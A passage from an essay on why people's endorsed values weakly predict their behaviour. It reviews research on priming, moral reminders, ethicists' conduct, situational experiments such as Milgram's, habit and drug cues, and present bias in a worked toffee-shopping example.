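In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, an earlier paper on the same week of reports, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) found that people's values had a substantially different order of importance during their activities than in general. They concluded that a value's importance in the moment depends more on the situation than on its general rank. This difference need not come from hypocrisy or weakness. A mother who puts her children first may still spend most of Tuesday on a bus, at a desk and in a queue, where she has few chances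 to help them. Participants also said that other people or circumstances had imposed about three in ten of their activities.

The reports are limited evidence of what motivated people. Participants rated an act shortly after doing it, and like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers with the stockings, they may have supplied a sensible motive that played no part. Some may have answered carelessly. The researchers excluded 97 reports in which participants rated all nine values "very important", including some about eating or resting. A person can also have a value state they don't endorse. If the app had prompted the shopper as she finished her toffees, she could truthfully have reported that enjoying herself was very important at that moment.

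### What a value seems to require

People who share a value can also disagree about which actions serve it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, use the example of electric cars. Caring about nature will draw someone to an electric car only if she thinks it is better for the environment than the alternatives, and will put her off if she thinks it is worse.

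To test this, researchers gave 1,724 people short descriptions of choices. Some people read a neutral description, some read that the behaviour served a certain value, and some read that it worked against that value. Their beliefs about the behaviour strongly affected how closely their values matched their attitudes and intentions, and even whether the relation was positive or negative. The researchers didn't observe real choices, but the results suggest one reason why correlations between values and behaviour are weak. If half of the people who love nature buy electric cars for its sake and the other half refuse them for its sake, a survey could find no correlation, even though everyone acted on the value.

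This makes it harder to say when someone has failed to live by a value. The father who insists that he is only raising his voice may sincerely understand yelling differently from most people, or he may have adopted a definition that excuses his behavior.

*When values matter*, a series of experiments by Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, found that people's values predicted their intentions better for the distant future than for the near future. Practical considerations predicted intentions better for nearer situations. For example, someone asked in January about volunteering in June may think about who needs help, but if asked about volunteering tomorrow, she may think about how to get there. People's plans may therefore reflect their values better than their day-to-day behavior does.

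### Does bringing a value to mind change behaviour?

If endorsed values often fail to guide behavior because they aren't active, activating them should help. Six studies in *Motivated decision-making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) support this idea. In some of them, the researchers *primed* environmental values, which means they exposed people to something associated with those values to bring them to mind more easily. People then paid more attention to environmental information and made greener consumer choices, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, people whose altruistic values were central to their self-image gave in line with those values when something had made them focus on themselves.

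These results fit Schwartz's view that a value influences action only when it is both important to the person and active. But they date from a time when psychologists rarely registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which made it easier to find and publish effects that were due to chance.

*Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* later reported tests of several established ways of priming values, one in a large online sample and the other in a sample of the general population. Neither study found strong or consistent effects on people's values, choices or intentions, although people's values still correlated with their choices. These results make it unsafe to assume that a brief prime will reliably activate a value. They don't directly refute Verplanken and Holland, because the abstracts don't describe the same materials and choices.

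Researchers have the same dispute about priming in general. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that people who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the effect. Yet *Priming Behavior*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 351 studies by Dai, Yang and colleagues, found that primes changed behaviour by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to put about 64% of the primed group above the control group's average. The estimate stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

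Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion by looking only at close replications, which repeat an earlier experiment as exactly as possible. Of the 70 they found, 18 involved an author of the original study, and 12 of those found a significant effect in the expected direction. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero.

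The two reviews cover different sets of studies, so both could be accurate summaries. Close replications tend to target famous findings, and some less famous findings may be sound. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the best one. Dai and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis of money primes that found significant effects in published and unpublished reports but not in pre-registered ones. The independent replications deserve more weight, at least for subtle primes.

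Dai and colleagues' results resemble Verplanken and Holland's in one respect. Primes that named a behaviour or goal, such as achieving, had less effect when researchers had made that behaviour less valuable to people. When primes work, it may be mainly because they prompt people to do what they already want to do.

Activating a value may still affect what people do, even though the evidence for priming is weak. A prime is usually a faint, indirect signal, and it may fail to activate the value at all. The man who forgot about the coffee growers might ignore the word "fair" in a puzzle but change his mind if his daughter asked which jar was better for the farmers.

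### Moral reminders

An open reminder should be a better test. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that thinking about morality makes this harder. They had students write down either ten books they had read in high school or as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Some marked their own work and could exaggerate their scores for money without being caught. Among them, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.2 grids on average, and those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.8. Students who couldn't cheat averaged 3.1.

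In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication whose main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. When people could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* grids than those who had listed books, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If recalling the commandments has any effect in this task, the effect is far smaller than the original study suggested.

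In 2012, a team that included Mazar and Ariely reported a related finding, that people were more honest on forms if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling them in rather than afterward. In 2020, the same researchers and others published several failed replications. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after independent analysts found strong evidence that data from its field experiment had been fabricated.

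Explicit promises have a better record of influencing behavior. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could evade a tax by misreporting their earnings. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no reliable effect, and experts couldn't predict which oaths would work best.

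Recalling the commandments only reminds someone that stealing is wrong, which she already knew, whereas after swearing to report her income honestly, she would have to break her word to cheat. The study didn't isolate that difference as the cause. People also played for small sums soon after taking the oath, so the results don't show whether an oath in January would affect a tax return in April.

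### Does thinking about ethics make people act better?

If careful moral reflection improves behaviour, ethics professors, who do more of it than most people, should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors in the United States with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, eating meat, calling one's mother and other matters, and checked some of the answers against voting records or by sending emails that seemed to come from students. Overall, the ethicists didn't behave noticeably better than the other professors.

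The results on meat are the most striking. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy. These differences in reported meat-eating could be due to chance.

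Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they were both stricter about eating meat and less likely to report eating it. So the gap between values and behavior isn't inevitable, even on that question.

These comparisons don't show how the same people would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps some people take up ethics because they find it hard to be good. Judging that something is bad is also different from endorsing a value in the sense of wanting to be guided by it. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than good by their own standards. An ethicist might conclude that eating beef is wrong, see her colleagues order it, and decide that she doesn't need to be better than they are. She would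 then have changed her opinion about beef without deciding to live by it.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then ran an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned the students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed the topic for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

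The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

They found a similar drop in a later study of three classes, from 51% to 42%, while purchases in a comparison group didn't change. That study is weaker in one respect, because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the comparison group. Half of the students in the classes also watched footage from factory farms, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. At another American college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues randomly assigned students to a 50-minute talk about meat, climate change and health. Those who heard it ate meat 5.6 percentage points less often, and the effect lasted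 for three years.

These findings are some of the best evidence on whether reflection affects behaviour, because they come from actual purchases. But something other than the arguments may have changed what students bought. They may have been disgusted by what they learned, or come to think that people like them were giving up meat. Those who heard the talk on climate and health may have acted partly out of self-interest. The receipts cover only what students bought on campus, so the students could have eaten more meat elsewhere.

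One class affected students, while a career in ethics made little difference to professors, perhaps because the class concerned a single act that students performed several times a week and could change by choosing a different lunch. A professor who has spent thirty years on theories of justice may never have asked what they imply about her lunch, and she has had all that time to get used to eating as she does.

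### From intention to behaviour

Some of the students who changed their minds kept buying meat. They may not have intended to stop, or they may have intended to and failed. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran examined the second possibility in a 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise or use condoms, and then measured what they did. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The average person in the treated groups ranked above about 75% of the control group on intention but only about 64% on behaviour.

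Changing what people intend changes what they do, but by considerably less. Intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour, when other people might react to it, and when they could do it often in the same surroundings and so form a habit, as the man who clears his plate every evening can.

In a 2002 review of earlier meta-analyses, Sheeran found an average correlation of .53 between intention and behaviour. This probably overstates the effect of intentions, because some people intend to do what they already do, such as runners who plan to run next week. Even without correcting for this, the figure helps explain why values predict behaviour so weakly. Suppose that valuing health correlates at .4 with intending to exercise, and that it affects exercise only through that intention. Valuing health should then correlate with exercise at .4 × .53, or about .21.

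Sheeran also distinguished two ways people depart from their intentions. In the studies he reviewed, typically 47% of those who intended to do something didn't do it, while only 7% of those who intended not to do it did it anyway. Many of these studies concerned things that take effort, such as exercising or going for a medical screening, where doing nothing is easy. The shopper has the opposite problem, because she intends not to buy something. People who intend to exercise can often close some of the gap by deciding when and where they will do it, but this would help the shopper less, because she already knows when and where she will see the toffees.

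## How much do situations and learned cues change behaviour?

Psychologists have used two largely separate approaches to study how situations affect behaviour. Some have staged minor moral tests, such as an encounter with a stranger who needs help, and varied the circumstances. Others have studied cues that people have learned to associate with a reward or a routine, such as toffees on a shelf. The moral tests are more famous and have led some philosophers to doubt that people have characters in the traditional sense. But several of these studies had very few participants, and few measured what the participants valued. The research on learned cues is larger and gives a better idea of when a situation is likely to override an endorsed value.

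### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave almost 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. In one test, they secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the originals with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. The researchers could then see who had changed an answer.

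Children's scores on two different honesty tests correlated at only about .23 on average, so a child who was more honest than most on one test had roughly a 57% chance of being more honest than most on another. Children were much more consistent when the temptation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key in March correlated at .79 with copying from a similar key in October.

Children can have a general tendency to be honest even if single tests of honesty correlate only weakly. As with values, totals are more predictable than single acts. If tests correlate at .23, children's totals over nine tests should correlate at about .73 with their totals over nine others. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency to be honest.

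Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development, noted that the children in this research who cheated disapproved of cheating at least as strongly as those who didn't. The children who cheated may have sincerely valued honesty and failed to act on it, or they may have said what they knew adults wanted to hear.

### The dime and the groaning man

In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin-return slot of some public telephones in shopping centres. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, reports that 14 of the 16 people who found a dime helped her pick up the papers, but only one of the 25 who found nothing did.

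Philosophers like this example because the dime is so trivial that nobody would offer "I didn't find a dime" as a reason for walking past. But an effect this large in a sample of 41 people should make us suspicious, and Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 1974. Levin and Isen also reported that people who found a dime were more likely to post an apparently lost letter. According to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Weyant and Clark tried this in 1976 and found no increase. The atlas is incomplete, and its list of *Studies published in the 1970s* omits both the original telephone experiment and Blevins and Murphy's failure to repeat it. On present evidence, it would be unwise to base any conclusion about human character on the dime experiments.

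Being late is a more believable influence. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to record a short talk in the building next door. They told some students they were late, others that an assistant was ready for them, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

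Of the students with time to spare, 63% (five of eight) helped in some way, even if only by telling someone about the man. So did 45% (ten of 22) of the middle group and 10% (one of ten) of those who were late. The experiment had only 40 students, so these percentages are less precise than they sound. If one more of the late students had helped, an exact statistical test would no longer have distinguished the late group from the rest. It is still easy to believe that hurried people help less, but we can't tell from this experiment how much less.

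The experiment also tested whether bringing a value to mind makes people act on it. About half of the students were preparing to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man left half dead by robbers. The others were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. Ten of the 19 students assigned the parable helped, compared with six of the 21 assigned the other topic. Darley and Batson report that this difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with anything from slightly less helping to about 50 percentage points more. The study is often cited as showing that the parable made no difference, though Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data favoured the view that it increased helping.

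We can learn more about how endorsed values fail from what the students said afterwards. Almost all of the late students said the man might have needed help, but some had not realised this as they passed him. As with the man who grabs the nearest coffee, concern for others never entered into their decision. Other students seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had noticed the man and decided to go on. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them. They had two people to help and chose the wrong one, so "conflict, rather than callousness" may explain what they did.

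In an earlier session, Darley and Batson had measured something close to a value by asking the students whether they treated religion as a means to other ends, an end in itself, or a search for meaning. None of these attitudes predicted who would help. Among the 16 who did help, the more doctrinally orthodox students were more likely to insist on staying with the man after he said he was fine, sometimes to tell him about the strength to be found in Christ. Those who saw religion as a search were more inclined to take his word for it. Darley and Batson suggest that the situation has most influence on whether people stop, because they decide in an instant, and that character has more influence on how they help, because that takes longer. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, which came from only 16 people.

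### Obedience and the missing experimenter

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s had larger groups, with 40 people in most versions, and he varied the situation more systematically. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

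| Situation | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch while the participant does a related task | 93% |
| The learner protests from the next room | 65% |
| The learner is in the same room | 40% |
| The participant has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 10% |
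| The participant chooses the level of shock | 3% |

People don't foresee these results. When Milgram described the experiment to others and asked how far they would go themselves, their average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought at most one or two in a hundred people would reach 450.

The last row of the table is the best evidence of what the participants valued. When they were free to choose, almost nobody wanted to give the learner severe shocks. The obedient participants in other versions were presumably similar people, and many of them sweated, argued and asked to stop while they kept pressing the switches. They seem to have acted against something they cared about. But they may also have cared about keeping their agreement with the experimenter, and Milgram didn't ask them beforehand which of these commitments they would want to guide them.

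For ethical reasons, later researchers have repeated only parts of the procedure. In 2009, Jerry Burger stopped participants after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent were ready to continue, compared with about 83% in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a ten-switch version in Poland and reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed the last switch. The basic finding has held up much better than the dime result, but its interpretation is less certain. Gina Perry and colleagues went back to Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to continue. Some of the others may have obeyed because they suspected that nobody was being hurt.

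### When strangers step in

These experiments can leave the impression that people seldom help when it is inconvenient or dangerous. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined what bystanders did in 219 real arguments and fights, using silent street-camera footage from Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. The researchers counted bystanders as intervening if, for example, they made calming gestures, held an aggressor back or comforted a victim.

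At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate didn't differ detectably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%.

This is good news for victims, but it doesn't show that most people live up to their values. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. If each of 16 people independently had a 14% chance of stepping in, at least one would do so 91% of the time. Many of those who stood back may have thought others were already dealing with it, which is sometimes a good reason. The camera operators recorded incidents in nightlife and business districts, so the figures may not apply to a quiet street.

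The footage does correct the older experiments in one way. Someone who walks past a groaning man may not have decided whether anything is wrong, while a fist fight leaves much less doubt. The presence of other people makes individuals less likely to help in many staged emergencies, but a meta-analysis cited in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* found no such effect in violent or dangerous ones. Someone who sees a friend in a fight can also tell quickly that it concerns him, and according to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of later camera studies, people's social relationships predict whether they intervene.

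### Is the situation stronger than the person?

In Darley and Batson's data, being in a hurry correlated at −.37 with helping. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several classic experiments, including this one and Milgram's, into correlations of about .36 to .42. A person's values predict a year of matching activities about as well. Critics of personality research had often dismissed correlations of this size as too weak to matter, while treating the same experiments as proof that situations are powerful.

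The comparison doesn't show that person and situation are equally important, because experimenters decide how far apart to set their conditions. Telling students they were 20 minutes late would probably have produced a larger correlation, and telling them they were slightly late a smaller one. Similarly, a value will look more powerful in a study whose participants differ widely in how strongly they hold it. It makes more sense to ask how a particular change in circumstances affects people with a particular value, but the moral experiments rarely show this.

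### What Harman and Doris concluded

Gilbert Harman drew the boldest conclusion from this research, writing in the abstract of a 1999 paper (on PhilArchive) that there is "no evidence that people have character traits" of the kind ordinary moral thought assumes. He attributed our belief in them to the *fundamental attribution error*, the habit of overlooking the situation and explaining what people do by their character. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that psychologists have found this habit mainly in experiments, and that there are good reasons to doubt that it pervades everyday judgement. Harman later softened his position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes him as saying in 2009 that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits.

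In *Character and Consistency*, Doris argues against what he calls *globalism*, the view that an honest person will be reliably honest in very different situations, including difficult ones, and is likely to have other good traits too. He accepts that people differ in lasting ways, but thinks their traits are *local*, meaning that they hold only in narrow circumstances. One of the schoolchildren, for example, might never copy from an answer key but regularly lie about athletic scores. A local trait can last for years, so this view fits both the .23 and the .79 in Hartshorne and May's results.

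Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data but denies that they test character. He objects that the experimenters ignored how the participants understood the situation. A boy who pockets coins left on a table may think he is entitled to keep what he finds, in which case he hasn't acted against any commitment to honesty. He also objects that some of the behaviour has little to do with the trait in question. Picking up dropped papers is polite, but a compassionate person could leave them on the ground without acting against anything she cares about.

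In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar argues that the critics have the wrong idea of character. They test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as helping whenever someone needs it. In the Aristotelian tradition, a person's character is all her beliefs, desires, goals and values, and how she reasons from them. A virtuous person's motives support one another, a harmony that few people achieve. Kamtekar would explain the seminarians' behaviour by the obstacles to this harmony, not by the absence of character. A student who hurried on because he had promised to be there might have been acting on his character.

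This reply works for the promise, but not for the dime, because finding a dime gives nobody a reason to help. It also works badly for the students who didn't realise that the man might need help, because they never weighed helping him against keeping their appointment. Doris thinks such cases are a problem for anyone who says virtue lies in noticing what matters, since noticing seems to depend on the situation too.

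Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill, like playing the piano. A pianist adjusts her movements to the piece, and a kind person similarly learns what kindness requires in new circumstances. This explains why virtue could be rare and still be something that people can work towards. But skills tend to be narrow. Experts on baseball trivia remember facts about baseball unusually well but other facts no better than anyone else, whereas a skill of living well would have to cover nearly everything. Learners also need feedback, and a man who is unkind to his sister may never get the kind of clear feedback that a chess player gets from losing a game.

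Christian Miller accepts that few people are virtuous. He argues that most have *mixed* traits, which are neither virtues nor vices but operate across many situations rather than only in narrow ones. Someone with a mixed trait in place of honesty believes that cheating is wrong and wants to think of herself as honest, but she also wants to do well and avoid embarrassment. She therefore cheats when she can gain by it and still think well of herself. On this account, an endorsed value is a lasting cause of behaviour, but only one of several. Some of Miller's evidence came from experiments in which moral reminders reduced cheating. That evidence is weaker now that one of those experiments, the Ten Commandments study, has failed to replicate.

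### What this means for endorsed values

On Doris's account, someone has the trait of honesty only if she reliably acts honestly, but she can endorse honesty as a value and fail at it every day. Doris gives the example of a married person who gets a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague while their spouse is away. This person sincerely values fidelity but would be wise to doubt whether that will be enough to keep them faithful "once the candles are lit and the wine begins to flow".

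To show that a situation made people act against a value they endorsed, an experimenter would need to find out what the participants endorsed, put some of them under pressure, and check whether they thought the value applied in that situation. None of the famous experiments did all of this. The obedience studies come closest, because the participants' distress and their restraint when free to choose the shock level both suggest that they cared about not hurting the learner. The seminary study shows how a person could fail to act on concern for others without noticing. Neither lets us estimate how often people fail to act on their considered values in ordinary life, where situations like these are rare.

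### Food and drug cues

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Rebecca Boswell and Hedy Kober combined 69 results from 45 reports on food cues and craving, covering 3,292 people. People who reacted more strongly to food cues, or craved food more, tended to eat more, weigh more or gain more weight (a correlation of .33). Reactions to pictures and videos of food predicted these outcomes about as well as reactions to real food, and better than reactions to smells.

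That correlation shows that people who respond strongly to cues tend to eat more, but not how much less they would eat without the cues, since someone who loves food may both crave it and eat a lot of it. Experiments that randomly assign people to see a cue can measure this better. In another 2016 meta-analysis, Emma Boyland and colleagues examined experiments on food advertisements. Children who saw the advertisements ate about 0.56 standard deviations more than children who didn't, but adults ate the same amount either way, so a picture of food doesn't automatically make people eat more. However, an advertisement is a weaker cue than a bag of toffees within reach, and a typical experiment lasts less than an hour.

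Drug cues have a clearer effect on what people want. In 1999, Brian Carter and Stephen Tiffany combined 41 studies that compared how people with addictions reacted to things associated with their drug, such as a lit cigarette or a syringe, and to neutral objects. The drug cues increased craving by about 0.92 standard deviations on average, but heart rate by only about 0.21.

In a 2022 meta-analysis of 237 studies and 51,788 people, Nilofar Vafaie and Kober examined whether such reactions predict what people later do. Each one-unit increase in the measures of cues and craving was associated with roughly double the odds of later drug use or relapse (odds ratio 2.05). That would raise a one-in-five chance of relapse to about one in three. When Vafaie and Kober adjusted for the likelihood that journals had published too few weak or null results, the odds ratio fell to 1.31, which would raise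 a one-in-five chance to only about one in four.

The analysis combined exposure to cues, the reactions they caused, and craving that arose without any particular cue. People with severe addictions probably have more of all three and are more likely to relapse anyway, so the odds ratio doesn't measure the effect of a cue by itself. But these findings are more relevant to endorsed values than most of the moral experiments. Many participants were trying to stop using the drug, which is reasonable evidence of what they wanted on reflection, and the researchers followed them to see what they did. Even the smaller estimate is based on hundreds of studies, while the finding about hurried seminarians depends on the behaviour of ten people.

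### Stale popcorn

A cue can also prompt a familiar action without making anyone crave the result. In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a campus cinema either fresh popcorn or week-old popcorn, which they disliked. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate much less of it when it was stale. Those with a strong habit of doing so ate about the same amount either way.

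When the researchers repeated this in a meeting room where people watched music videos, even those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn. In another study at the cinema, they told some people to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. This interrupted the usual sequence of movements, and people with strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn too.

Hunger or a taste for popcorn can't easily explain this pattern, because people would have had both in the meeting room too, and neither depends on which hand someone uses. The cinema seems to have triggered the habit, which then continued with little influence from what the person wanted. But the researchers didn't create the habits, so people who often ate popcorn at the cinema could have differed from the others in other ways. The finding would also be more secure if an independent team had repeated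 it with a large sample. The decision was also very low-stakes. Eating stale popcorn shows that someone isn't attending to the taste, which is very different from eating something she has resolved to give up.

An earlier study by Wood and colleagues followed students moving to a new university and asked about their habits of exercising, watching television and reading the newspaper. Students with strong habits tended to carry on as before if their new surroundings resembled the old ones, whatever they now intended, but their intentions had more influence on their behaviour if the surroundings had changed. This suggests that a move can give people an opportunity to act on the values they endorse.

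### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

One dramatic example of a change of surroundings is the return home of American soldiers who had used heroin in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins led a study of army enlisted men who returned to the United States in September 1971. Her team drew one random sample from all the returning men and another from those who had tested positive for drugs as they left Vietnam. The researchers interviewed about 900 men eight to twelve months after their return, took urine samples to check their answers, and interviewed many of them again two years later.

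Nearly half of the men in the general sample had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about 20% said they had been addicted. Of those who had been addicted, only about 5% became addicted again in their first year home, and about 12% did within three years. At the time, doctors expected most people they treated for heroin addiction to relapse within months.

Leaving the cues behind probably helped the men recover, since the barracks, the friends they smoked with and the boredom between patrols were all in Vietnam. But other explanations also fit the results. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and so pure that soldiers could smoke it. At home it was expensive and weak, users generally had to inject it, and family and employers disapproved of it. Many men had used it to get through a year of war that was now over for them. Most had also been addicted for only a short time.

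Two further facts suggest that cues don't fully explain the men's recovery. The army tested every soldier before departure and delayed those who failed. The men knew about the test, and only about one in ten tested positive, roughly half the proportion who said they had been addicted. Many of the addicted men must therefore have stopped while still in Vietnam, where heroin was easy to get but they had a strong reason to give it up. Moreover, about half of the men who had been addicted took narcotics again at home, and most of these didn't become addicted again, even though taking the drug is a stronger cue than the places where they used to take it.

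The comparison with civilian patients is also misleading, as Robins pointed out. People usually enter treatment because they have failed to stop by themselves. Her team found everyone who had been addicted, including the many who would never have seen a doctor. The few veterans who entered treatment often relapsed, much like civilian patients. So the study shows that heroin addiction is less permanent than doctors believed, but not how many of the men would have relapsed if they had gone home to the same cues.

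### Why some cues are more reliable than others

A dime found in a telephone and a lighter on a table might both affect what someone does next, but the evidence for the lighter is much better. Learning history may explain why. A person who has smoked 20 cigarettes a day for ten years has lit about 73,000, and each time a lighter or something like it came just before the nicotine. Few people have ever found a dime and then picked up a stranger's papers, so if the dime has any effect, it must work indirectly, perhaps by improving the person's mood.

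The effect of a cue depends on the person's own history with it. Cynthia Conklin and colleagues asked smokers to photograph places where they usually smoked and places where they didn't. When the smokers later looked at the photographs, they craved a cigarette more when they saw the places where they smoked, even when the pictures contained no cigarettes. An outsider could not have guessed which places would have this effect.

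The strength of the cue matters too. Milgram's experimenter stood in the room and repeated his orders. When he gave them by telephone instead, obedience fell by about two thirds. Most primes are far weaker than orders given either way. But some strong situations change behaviour without a learned cue. The late seminarians would have had a reason to hurry even if nobody had ever rushed them before.

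Knowing whether a person wants what a cue signals also helps predict their behaviour, but less than we might hope. In a 2014 experiment, Poppy Watson and colleagues taught people to press one key for chocolate and another for popcorn, then let them eat one of the two until they were full. Without any cues, people pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but seeing a picture associated with that food still made them more likely to press its key. Similarly, a good lunch before going to the supermarket may well reduce the shopper's appetite for toffee, but she could still reach for the bag when she sees it on the shelf.

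## Why would a rational person pay to avoid a temptation?

Staying out of the aisle seems sensible if the shopper may reach for the toffees even after a good lunch, but under the standard economic theory of choice it only wastes a few minutes. The theory describes a consistent chooser, who ranks her options in one fixed order and takes the best one available. If she would rather go without toffees, she will leave them on the shelf, so she gains nothing by keeping away. If she would rather have them, keeping away stops her from getting what she wants. Either way, she should never pay to have fewer options.

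Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, pointed out that having fewer options can help when other people are involved. An army that burns the bridge behind it may win without a fight, because the enemy can see that it won't retreat. Schelling later noticed that people use similar tactics on themselves. He described a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in disgust, swearing never to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Schelling thought we could treat this person as two people who take turns in charge, each with an interest in limiting what the other can do.

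### Ulysses and the mast

The traditional example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. Their singing lures sailors to their deaths, but he wants to hear it and survive. So he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released.

The economist Robert Strotz quoted this passage at the start of a mid-1950s paper about people who make a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz showed that this can happen to anyone who doesn't discount the future at a constant rate. Such a person may fail to notice the problem and keep changing her plans. If she does notice, she can bind herself as Ulysses did, or she can choose the best plan she will actually follow.

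In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that Ulysses is neither fully rational nor simply irrational. A fully rational man wouldn't need to be tied up to resist the Sirens. But Ulysses knows his weakness and gets what he wants indirectly, by having himself tied to the mast, which an irrational man wouldn't have thought to do.

Paying to avoid a temptation works only if the person can't undo the arrangement once the craving starts. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) retells a story in which the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, hired porters to stop him from entering opium dens. When his craving grew, he hired other porters to scare off the first ones.

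### Present bias in the sweets aisle

A common explanation for such reversals is *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive immediately. Economists usually express it with a formula that Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, trace back to a 1968 model of how one generation weighs its own welfare against its descendants'. David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997:

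$$U^t = u_t + \beta \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \delta^{s-t} u_s$$

Here $U^t$ is how good a plan looks at time $t$, $u_t$ is what the person gets at that moment, and $u_s$ is what she gets at a later time $s$. The factor $\delta$ is ordinary discounting, which makes each further period count a little less. The factor $\beta$ is the present bias, which shrinks the weight of all later payoffs by the same proportion if it is below 1.

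Suppose $\delta$ is 1 and the shopper's $\beta$ is 0.5, so immediate effects count fully and later ones count half. Eating the toffees makes her better off by 6 in the shop and worse off by 10 later. Going the long way makes her worse off by 1 in the shop.

| Plan | Judged at home | Judged in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, buy nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | −1 |
| Short route, eat toffees | 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 |

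At home, she thinks eating the toffees would be the worst outcome, but in the shop it looks like the best. The only change is that the pleasure is now immediate, while the ill effects are still in the future. Her tastes are the same, and she has learned nothing new about toffee.

Her response depends on whether she foresees the change. A *sophisticated* agent knows that her $\beta$ will still be 0.5 in the shop and that the short route therefore leads to the toffees. From home, she is choosing between −0.5 and −2, so she commits to the long route. She would do so even if it meant a loss of almost 4 in the shop.

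A *naive* agent believes that her future self will have no present bias. She expects to weigh 6 against the full 10 and walk past. The long route looks like a waste to her, so she goes down the aisle and ends up eating the toffees.

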